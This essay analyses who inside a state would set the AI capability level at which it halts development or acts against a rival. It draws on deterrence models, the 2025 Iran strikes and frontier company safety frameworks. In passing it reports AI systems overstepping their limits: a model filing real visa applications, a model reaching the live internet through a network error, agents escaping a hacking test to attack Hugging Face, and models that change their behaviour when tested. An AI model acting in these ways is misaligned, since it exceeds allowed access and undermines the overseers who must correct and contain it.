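# Whose judgement sets a state's AI danger threshold

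## What an AI danger threshold is and why it depends on who is judging

A state's AI danger threshold is the level of AI capability past which the state would stop developing stronger systems, or act against a rival that kept developing them, for fear of a loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, contain or shut down an AI system. The threshold matters most in arguments about deterrence between the United States and China, where a shared fear of losing control is one of the few things that might restrain both governments.

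The people who would have to act on the fear do not share one view, although most of these arguments treat each state as a single person with one threshold. Engineers who test a new model, executives who sell it, analysts who watch a rival's data centres, military planners and the head of government may each set the threshold at a different level. The state's threshold then depends on whose judgement prevails.

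### Why fear of losing control might restrain a state

Definitions of loss of control differ more in wording than in substance. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several routes to it. Companies and armies may come to depend so heavily on automated decisions that switching the systems off would ruin them. One person may deliberately release a powerful agent without safeguards. Or AI systems may take over AI research itself, with each generation designing the next faster than people can check the work. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this last process an "intelligence recursion" and think that running it at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control.

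A threshold suits the recursion best, because somebody has to decide to start it and could decide not to. It suits gradual dependence badly, because if control is lost through many small steps, each sensible when someone took it, there may be no level of capability at which anyone would have thought to stop.

Fear of losing control of an AI system ought to restrain even a selfish state, since an uncontrolled system would threaten the country that built it as well as others. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue this in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the premises of people who want to race. Those people expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to be able to overpower a great power's armed forces. A superintelligence that could do that could also overpower its makers if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman therefore treat the contest as a trust dilemma,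 in which each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the other to.

This kind of restraint requires leaders to feel the fear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list loss of control as a third danger of racing, alongside defeat by a rival and war, and doubt that governments will give it due weight. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may well dismiss it as science fiction.

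The best-known attempt to build a deterrence regime on these dangers is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues model on nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for AI dominance endangers its rivals because its system could either escape and threaten everybody or obey its makers and let them dominate everybody else. Rivals therefore have a motive to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and they can do so because large data centres are hard to protect. They could start with espionage, then escalate to covert tampering with training, open cyberattacks, and finally missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Each state holds back because it expects this response. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI powers already live under these conditions and should maintain them. The policy researcher Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*,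 is less sure, and splits the argument into three premises: China would expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it, China would respond with sabotage, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these premises probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to roughly 25% for the whole argument.

### One state, one judgement

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk. This claim relies on the unitary actor assumption, which simplifies by treating a state as having one set of beliefs and preferences, as a single person would. Writers on AI races seldom defend this assumption at length, but Delaney states it openly, treating the United States and China as "unified actors making coherent decisions". He concedes that this fits the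 United States less well, because private companies there make many of the key choices about AI.

The assumption is easiest to see in formal models, where it determines what a threshold can be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, it has an 85% chance of a safe outcome and a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does win, the outcome is safe. The model's "catastrophic threshold" is how bad losing control must be for a state to do better by pausing than by racing, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

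Each state has two such thresholds, one for when its rival pauses and one for when its rival races. Roussel and colleagues plot two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, their formulas give evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest a threshold of about 1.6 if the rival pauses and about 8.9 if it races. A state that thinks loss of control is five times as bad as a safe win is good would therefore pause if its rival paused and race if its rival raced. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can then be confident that a sprint would succeed.

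In the model, a state's threshold can change with the rival's conduct but not with who is judging. The probability that a racing state's win leads to catastrophe is fixed at 15%, which leaves no room for disagreement about how dangerous the technology is. Yet Roussel and colleagues take that figure from a divided field. They cite survey results from more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. They list among the model's limits that it treats the cost as an objective fact, when real players would have beliefs about it, and that it treats nations as rational actors. They observe that an American governing party is also trying to keep power in a four-year election cycle, and that what helps it do so may conflict with the country's long-term interest.

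Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a bleaker account with a different kind of threshold. Two "risk-neutral sovereign agents" compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all the cognitive work that people do. Tan's thresholds are values that the AGI must reach before a state deploys it. At the preemption threshold, leading starts to pay better than following. At the survival threshold, deployment starts to be worthwhile in itself, once the state has counted the expected cost of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race the two are:

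preemption threshold = I / π

survival threshold = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investment costs I = 1, the system is safe with probability π = 0.8, and a catastrophe causes a loss of D = 10. The preemption threshold is then 1.25 and the survival threshold is 3.75. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. If D is 100 instead, the survival threshold rises to 26.25. The preemption threshold stays at 1.25 because the catastrophe would strike leader and follower alike, so its size doesn't affect the choice between leading and following.

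The two papers disagree about whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe would make states more cautious, because they differ on what a state achieves by holding back. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses might still win, and win safely, so its pause lowers the overall risk. In Tan's model, a state that declines to lead must follow a rival who deploys at the same risk, so its caution protects nobody. Tan excludes the outcome in which neither side deploys on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way, an assumption that is reasonable for some moments in a race but poor for others.

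Tan does allow beliefs to differ in one extension, the "Saviour's Trap", in which each side thinks its own safeguards are better than its rival's. This belief raises the value of leading by D × (π_self − π_rival), so the players who fear catastrophe most have the strongest motive to hurry. The disagreement is still between the two rivals, and neither model includes a government whose safety advisers and generals interpret the same evidence differently.

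Treating each state as a single player is a reasonable starting point for some purposes, such as studying whether two states could settle into mutual restraint. It becomes a problem when people within a state have very different thresholds, because the model's single number could then be the threshold of any one of them.

### The threshold of an individual actor

Existing public commitments reveal little about such differences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds that governments and companies have set so far as largely qualitative or tied to capabilities. Its example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase that lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Two officials could endorse that phrase and still call for a halt at very different levels of risk.

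A simple formula shows what they would be disagreeing about. It is ordinary expected-value reasoning, though none of the models above applies it to people inside a state. Actor i stops at the lowest capability c for which

p_i(c) × L_i ≥ B_i

Here p_i(c) is the actor's risk estimate, the probability of losing control that the actor assigns to capability c. L_i is how bad the actor thinks the loss would be. B_i is the benefit of going on, which includes revenue, scientific gains, military strength and not being overtaken by a rival. Dividing both sides by L_i gives p_i(c) ≥ B_i/L_i. The ratio B_i/L_i is the actor's risk tolerance, the highest probability of losing control that the actor will accept for the benefit. An actor who thinks the loss would be ten times as large as the benefit has a risk tolerance of 10%.

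(The rule assumes that the benefit arrives whether or not control fails. If it arrives only when control holds, the tolerance becomes B_i/(B_i + L_i), and 10% shrinks to about 9%. The difference is small as long as the loss is much larger than the benefit.)

The estimate of a risk and the tolerance for it can come from different people. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what probability would be acceptable, and Compton gave his own judgement of three in a million. The calculated risk was lower, and the test went ahead. In the formula, Compton's tolerance implies that the loss is more than 300,000 times as bad as the benefit is good. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would accept a risk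 of 10% or more, which implies a loss at most ten times the benefit. Competition raises the risk they accept by inflating the benefit, B, because nearly any gamble seems worth taking if falling behind looks intolerable.

An invented example shows how much the danger thresholds of five people in one country could differ. AI capability is scored from 0 to 100, and each person thinks the risk of losing control rises by a fixed amount with every point.

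| Actor | Estimated risk per point | Risk tolerance | Danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team at an AI company | 0.5% | 10% | 20 |
| Executives of the company | 0.25% | 10% | 40 |
| Intelligence agency | 0.2% | 10% | 50 |
| Political leader | 0.25% | 15% | 60 |
| Military planners | 0.2% | 14% | 70 |

The safety team, the executives and the intelligence agency all accept a 10% risk and differ only in their estimates of the danger. The executives and the political leader agree about the danger but differ in how much risk they tolerate, as do the intelligence agency and the military planners. Every other pair differs in both estimate and tolerance. For instance, the leader tolerates slightly more risk than the military planners but would stop ten points sooner, because the leader thinks each point is more dangerous.

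At capability 55, the safety team, the executives and the intelligence agency would want to stop, while the leader and the planners would carry on. Whether the country stops depends on which of them is the decisive actor, the person or body whose judgement settles a decision when others disagree. The effective threshold, the level at which the state as a whole would stop or act, could be any of the five actors' thresholds, or somewhere between them if the actors have to bargain.

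What would resolve the disagreement depends on which kind it is. Suppose new tests persuaded everyone that the risk is 0.25% a point. The thresholds would become 40, 40, 40, 60 and 56. The safety team and the executives would now agree, but the leader's threshold would still be twenty points higher than theirs. Closing that gap would require changing what the leader stands to gain or lose. A reliable halt by the rival might do this. If it cut the leader's tolerance from 15% to 10%, the leader's threshold would drop from 60 to 40 without any new evidence about the technology.

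In practice, the estimates may be nearly as hard to change as the tolerances. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree on whether people would detect a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, before it was too powerful to stop. They also note that leading systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour. A test that finds no problems might therefore reassure the executives without changing the safety team's estimate.

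The example also uses straight lines for simplicity. If the risk stayed near 1% up to capability 50 and then jumped to 40%, every tolerance in the table would give the same threshold, 50, and the only remaining dispute would be over where the jump occurs. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about a full-speed recursion suggests such a jump. Delaney, however, describes even the onset of self-improving AI as fuzzy and continuous. If risk rises gradually, small differences in tolerance move the threshold a long way.

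The benefit also changes as capability grows. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary moratorium that would begin once models show hazardous abilities such as hacking. They argue that militaries want exactly those abilities. A result that alarms a safety team may therefore lead military planners to expect a greater benefit. B would then rise along with p, and the planners' threshold would move further away as the technology advanced.

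### Stopping, withholding and sabotage

A state can act on its fear by stopping a training run (the long computation that produces a model), by letting the run finish but withholding the model from release, or by acting against a rival's project. The decisive actor may differ between these decisions. The published models address different ones, although they all describe simply what states do. Roussel and colleagues analyse a halt to development, Tan analyses deployment, and MAIM concerns action against a rival.

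Stopping a run is the most direct response to a recursion, which would take place inside a developer's own data centres. Withholding a release protects the public from a finished model and costs the company sales, but the company may still use the model for its own research. Delaying a release would therefore do little to reassure a safety team that mainly feared automated research, but a good deal for one that worried about how outsiders might use the model. The same person can reasonably hold one threshold for stopping a run and another for withholding a release.

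When a state considers acting against a rival, the capability in the formula is the rival's, which the state knows only through espionage or inspection. The state weighs the danger against the harm that sabotage could bring, including retaliation and perhaps war, rather than against the benefit of continuing. An attack would not be good evidence of where a state's danger threshold lies, since under MAIM a state might also attack out of fear that the rival's project will stay under control and make its owner dominant.

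In the United States, at least, one actor is unlikely to make all three decisions. Companies there start and stop training runs, but the government would decide whether to attack another country's data centres. Delaney expects the American government to play a larger role in managing AI once China begins sabotage, so who decides on training could change in the middle of a crisis.

Suppose that, of the five actors, the executives decide about training and the political leader decides about sabotage. Suppose also, generously, that the leader applies the same threshold of 60 to a rival's system as to a domestic one. The country would then halt its own training at the executives' threshold of 40 but not sabotage a rival's until 60. It would have two effective thresholds even though nobody in it had changed their mind.

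## The view that the head of government's judgement is the state's threshold

The simplest view is that the head of government's judgement sets the state's threshold. On this view, a country's engineers, executives and officials may have their own danger thresholds, but the state stops its own AI development or attacks a rival's only when its leader decides to. Most of the evidence comes from research on leaders and war, which does not discuss AI, so applying it to a danger threshold is an inference.

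### Why only the leader's judgement might count

The argument is strongest when the decision involves force. An intelligence analyst, a general or the head of an AI company who becomes convinced that a Chinese training run is about to escape control can't order an attack on the data centre. The American president can, as commander-in-chief. Congress has the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited strikes without asking it. Similarly, if China offered to halt in return for an American halt, it would want the American promise from someone who could make the rest of the government keep it.

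Advisers may understand the danger far better than the leader, but their estimates affect these decisions only as far as the leader accepts them. In the invented example above, the political leader has a threshold of 60, and the safety team thinks the risk is twice as high as the leader does. The leader's threshold would fall to 30 if the leader adopted the team's estimate, fall to 40 if the leader took the midpoint of the two risk estimates, and stay at 60 if the leader ignored the team. The leader decides how much weight to give the team and also chooses many of the advisers, a point that the political scientist Stephen Krasner made in defence of presidential control.

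Elizabeth Saunders, another political scientist, argues in *Leaders at War* (2011), a study of American military interventions, that leaders in the same position don't all decide in the same way. If they did, it would matter little who held the office. She sorts presidents by what they think causes threats. Some trace a threat to how another state is governed at home, while others look only at its foreign and security policy. Saunders takes her evidence of these beliefs from before each president took office, to reduce the risk of inferring them from the decisions they are meant to explain. Her main comparison is between Dwight Eisenhower, John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, who all faced the same Soviet rival and had to deal with Vietnam.

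Kennedy worried about other countries' domestic institutions and favoured interventions that tried to reshape them, such as counterinsurgency programmes in South Vietnamese villages. Eisenhower and Johnson were more concerned with outside aggression, and Johnson's war in Vietnam put much less weight on reforming the South. Saunders thinks such beliefs affect how a president weighs the costs and benefits of intervening. They also affect which options are ready when a crisis comes, because they influence what the president prepares for through appointments, budgets and new institutions. If AI is similar, a leader who sees it mainly as a contest with China may reach a crisis with good intelligence on Chinese data centres but few people able to judge whether an American model is still under control.

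Saunders studies a handful of presidents in detail. *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, draws on the life histories of more than 2,400 heads of state and government who held office between 1875 and 2004. It tests which experiences were associated with starting military disputes, allowing for differences between countries such as their power and political system. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start disputes, as were former rebels. The link with military service was weaker for leaders who had seen combat, perhaps because they had learned how much harm fighting does.

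These are averages and don't predict what a particular leader will do. Countries also don't choose leaders at random. A country that expects a war may prefer a soldier, so some of the association may reflect the country's situation rather than the leader's past. Still, today's heads of government may be comparable to soldiers without combat experience. They all know AI as a useful instrument, and none has lived through a serious loss of control. If living through the harm is what makes leaders careful, they will approach the danger threshold without that experience.

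### Iran in 2025

The closest precedent for a leader's judgement about a rival's dangerous technology is the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. On 25 March, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that American intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was at its highest level ever and was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

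Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. Four days later, when a reporter brought up Gabbard's testimony, President Donald Trump replied, "I don't care what she said." He thought Iran had been very close to having a weapon. On 20 June he said she was wrong. Gabbard responded that day, saying the media had taken her testimony out of context and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. On 22 June, Iranian time, American forces struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Congress had not voted on the attack. Later that week the Senate voted 53 to 47 against taking up a resolution to require congressional approval for further hostilities.

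The agencies' published assessment therefore did not bind the president. Neither the agencies nor Congress acted as a veto player, meaning someone whose consent a decision needs. In public, at least, the intelligence director moved towards the president's position rather than the reverse. This is good evidence that the leader is the decisive actor when an American government considers a limited attack on a weaker rival.

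The attack is much poorer evidence of the leader's threshold, because either a high estimate of the danger or a low tolerance for it could have led to the same attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agencies put the chance of an Iranian bomb within a year at 10%. A president who accepted that figure but would tolerate only 5% would attack. So would a president who tolerated 20% but privately put the chance at 40%. Better intelligence might have changed the second president's mind, but the first would still have attacked unless it led the agencies to halve their estimate.

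Trump's words give some support to both readings. His remark that Iran was very close to a weapon was an estimate, and it sounded more alarming than the agencies' assessment. But he had also long insisted that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, which implies a very low tolerance. Gabbard's testimony was about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, while Trump's reply was about how soon it could have one, so a president could accept all of her testimony and still think Iran was too close.

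The facts had also changed since March. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored Iran's programme, reported that the stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, had grown from about 275 kilograms in February to about 409 in May. Israel's attacks had also weakened Iran's air defences. That made an American strike less dangerous for the pilots, which would lower the risk a president was willing to accept from Iran even if he thought it no closer to a bomb than before.

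An American president might tolerate a much greater danger from a Chinese AI project before attacking, because China has nuclear weapons and could retaliate far more heavily than Iran. The danger would also be harder to judge, since inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium but AI capability has no comparably simple measure. The fear in 2025 was of a weapon that Iran's government would control, so we can learn little from the episode about how a president would respond to a system that its makers could not control, and even less about when a president would stop American companies.

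### Trump's statements on AI

In September 2026, Trump claimed roughly the role that this view gives a head of government. The heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had called for more safeguards, including government involvement. According to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, Trump answered on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that this was the third time in three days that Trump had pushed back against calls for regulation.

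In the formula, the line about winning concerns the benefit of going on, which Trump evidently thinks is enormous. He has also spoken about the probability of disaster. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". A leader who sincerely believed the risk was zero at every level of capability would have no danger threshold, however little risk he would accept. Trump may not believe this. He was arguing in public against regulation, and a president can call a warning a hoax while asking his staff to look into it.

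The vice president, JD Vance, had apparently not given the companies' warnings much weight either. He told reporters that their requests for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* interprets this as a worry that large firms wanted more favourable terms than their competitors. An adviser's estimate is easy to dismiss if the leader's circle thinks the adviser stands to gain from it.

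### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". It will coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He is a lawyer and former financial regulator with cybersecurity experience, not an AI researcher, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes.

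*US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, a Hindustan Times article relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, lists the vice chairs as Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The members include Vance, the defence secretary Pete Hegseth, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The charter gives the force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibilities. The force also reviews how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommends ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. The White House can extend the work or move it to an agency.

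This is roughly what the leader-centred view would predict. The president chose the people who will assess the risk, gave them their purpose and had them report to his own office. Clayton described that purpose as making sure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that the interests of Americans come first, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. An assessment that recommended a halt would have to go against the first of these aims.

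Clayton's best-known remark is that "the risk of not being first is high". This describes a disadvantage of stopping and does not estimate how likely an American system is to escape control, so it is best understood as a statement about tolerance. In the invented example, if fear of coming second made the benefit of continuing look a third larger to the political leader, the leader's tolerance would rise from 15% to 20% and the threshold from 60 to 80, even though the technology had not changed.

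He went on to say that being first would better enable the United States to address the risks, "particularly from our adversaries". He may have meant mainly cyberattacks and weapons. If he meant loss of control too, the remark goes further than raising a tolerance, because it implies that an American halt would leave the danger in worse hands. Suppose that the United States stopped and its rival went on to the same capability. Stopping would then remove only the difference between the two countries' risks, and the rule for stopping would become

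(p_self − p_rival) × L ≥ B

Here p_self is the risk if the United States continues and p_rival is the risk if the rival takes the lead. At capability 60, the leader in the example puts p_self at 15%. If the leader put p_rival at 10%, a halt would avoid only five percentage points of risk, well short of the 15 needed to justify it. If the leader thought the rival at least as likely to lose control, stopping alone would not make sense at any level of capability. Tan's "Saviour's Trap" rests on a similar distrust of the rival's safeguards. A halt by both countries would restore the original rule, so the same leader could refuse to stop alone and still agree to stop together.

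By early December, the force had issued procedures but, as far as has been reported, no figure for acceptable risk. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that at its first meeting, on 15 October, the force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and Sacks took charge of a risk study. Counted from that meeting, the 120 days end on 12 February 2027. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the resulting deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January. These steps could help to detect a loss of control, but none sets the capability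 or level of risk at which a company must stop.

### Whether a leader has a threshold before a crisis

A president may never have considered what probability of losing control of AI would be too high. In that case the state has no threshold for advisers to dispute or a rival to fear, and it won't have one until a crisis forces the president to decide.

The Iranian case gives this objection some support. American presidents had said for years that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, but that did not settle how much uranium Iran could have, or how few weeks it could be from a bomb, before the United States attacked. On 18 June 2025, Trump told reporters that nobody knew what he was going to do and that he liked to make final decisions at the last moment, because things change in war. The next day his press secretary said that he would decide within two weeks, and the United States attacked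 three days later. He may have been misleading Iran about a decision he had already made, so these statements don't prove that he was undecided, but an outsider could not have worked out his threshold from them.

Supporters of the leader-centred view can reply that a leader may be disposed to act at a certain point without having thought about it, and that this disposition is enough to give the state an effective threshold. Saunders gives some reason to think such dispositions exist, since the beliefs she studies were in place years before the decisions. But those beliefs are a rough guide. Knowing Kennedy's beliefs in 1960 might have helped someone predict what kind of intervention he would prefer, but not how badly a war would have to go before he ordered one.

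The reply therefore gives more support to the claim that the leader decides than to the idea of a fixed threshold. If the leader works out a position only during the crisis, the outcome may depend on who is present and what they report, which would give advisers some of the influence that the leader-centred view denies them. A leader might also have less time to decide about AI than about Iran. In the full-speed recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, a president who planned to wait until the last moment might not recognise it.

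### Whether leaving the risk to industry gives the judgement away

A leader can also have the final say and decline to use it. Hindustan Times reports that the Super Intelligence Force, under its charter, relies mainly on industry to manage AI risks. Bessent told an interviewer that "the people at the labs" must accept responsibility, and the September accord is voluntary. If the companies write their own standards and hire their own auditors, a company will normally decide when to stop an American training run. Compton's figure of three in a million was a small-scale precedent, since it came from a physicist rather than the president.

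A leader who delegates a decision can take it back, and in October the administration seemed to do so. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and looked for the real one when the practice version failed to load. The task force responded on 9 October that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) describe this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* as a break with an approach that had been voluntary at least in name. Michael was later assigned to design a system of early warnings from the companies.

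A leader who can withdraw delegated authority at will can still be the decisive actor, just as a board that lets managers run a company can still dismiss them. But the leader has to know when to step in, and the companies know more about their models than the government does. One of the visa applications dated from May and the other 19 from August, but Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late September and reported them in October. The delay did little damage because the State Department processed none of the applications. In a fast-moving training run, a delay that long could mean the president learned of a problem too late for his or her judgement to make a difference.

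The president would also need the legal power to stop a company, and it is unclear whether he has it. The statement of 9 October specified no penalties, as Curi and colleagues note. Clayton has said that enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. The department's AI task force, announced in November, concentrates on fraud, foreign misuse and other unlawful conduct, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. But a training run might become too dangerous without breaking any law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him the authority. A president who ordered an AI company to stop training might face the same challenge.

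Congress could supply the missing authority. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that on 18 November the senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton that the country could not "rely on individual companies" to deal with AI-enabled cyber threats, and asked for strong security standards for autonomous AI agents. A law that let the president halt a training run would bring his power over American developers closer to his power abroad, where he can order a strike on a rival's data centre on his own judgement. Without such a law, he may need a company's cooperation or a court's approval to shut down a data centre at home.

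## The view that AI developers set the threshold

American AI companies make most decisions to continue or halt their training runs without involving the president. A second view therefore holds that a state's frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, set its threshold. This view covers decisions to stop a run or withhold a release, but not attacks on a rival's data centres, which no company has the authority to order.

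### Why a developer's judgement might count most

A developer tests its own models, so it usually has the first evidence of danger and can act on it the same day. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training exploited an error in network settings to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Officials are not known to have any comparable view of a training run, and they would probably have to contact the company to stop one quickly.

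A company can also have a threshold in place before a crisis begins, when a president may not have one. In 2023, Anthropic published the first company framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, and that California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks for their AI laws.

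### How a test result becomes a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

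OpenAI's process begins with automated tests, and for each one the company chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model had crossed a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. If the group finds that it has, staff write a second report on how harm could come about, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

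The advisers hold a weak position. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members and its chair, can reject its advice, and can decide without its participation. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

The framework is also much more precise about capability than about risk. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no probability, so one chief executive could accept a remaining risk of 1% and another could accept 10%, and both would comply. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch similarly complained that the sections on safeguards rarely state how much assurance the safeguards must give, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

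The self-improvement threshold comes closest to the danger threshold as defined here. OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical level: it works as a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator. It might lag too far in the full-speed recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, because control could be lost before those several months had passed.

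Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, measured against 2018 to 2024. Two companies worried about the same process have therefore set thresholds at twice and five times the earlier rate. This is only a rough measure of their disagreement, because the baselines and the consequences of crossing the thresholds also differ. Still, a model could cross one threshold and fall well short of the other.

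The tests also do not always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and if the finding depends on judgement, it matters who makes it. In February 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold for automated research. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force until that month. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. These powers help the trust find out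 about a danger but don't let it stop a training run.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy matched each level of capability with a set of protections. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. It withdrew that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes both roadmaps with goals for its safety work and reports that estimate the risk from its deployed models. An amendment in April clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

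The argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses, it might only leave the lead to less careful ones. This is the rule (p_self − p_rival) × L ≥ B from the previous section, applied to competing companies instead of states.

Critics accept that circumstances may have changed but object that Anthropic also changed its promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant points out that the original text read as an unconditional commitment. If Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others adopted equivalent policies, it could have said so. The criticism is fair as a reading of the text. An outsider could predict a pause under the old policy from a model's capabilities and Anthropic's safeguards, but would now also need to know how far ahead Anthropic believes it is.

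OpenAI's threshold can also change in response to its competitors. Its framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but the least careful company can still lead the others to lower theirs.

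### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

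A second pause followed the September breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. Anthropic described its own pauses in a post of 31 August, and the Wall Street Journal was the first to report on GPT-6.1 Astra. In the table, RL stands for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

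| Date in 2026 | Firm | Action | Stated reason | Main danger | Reported government role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
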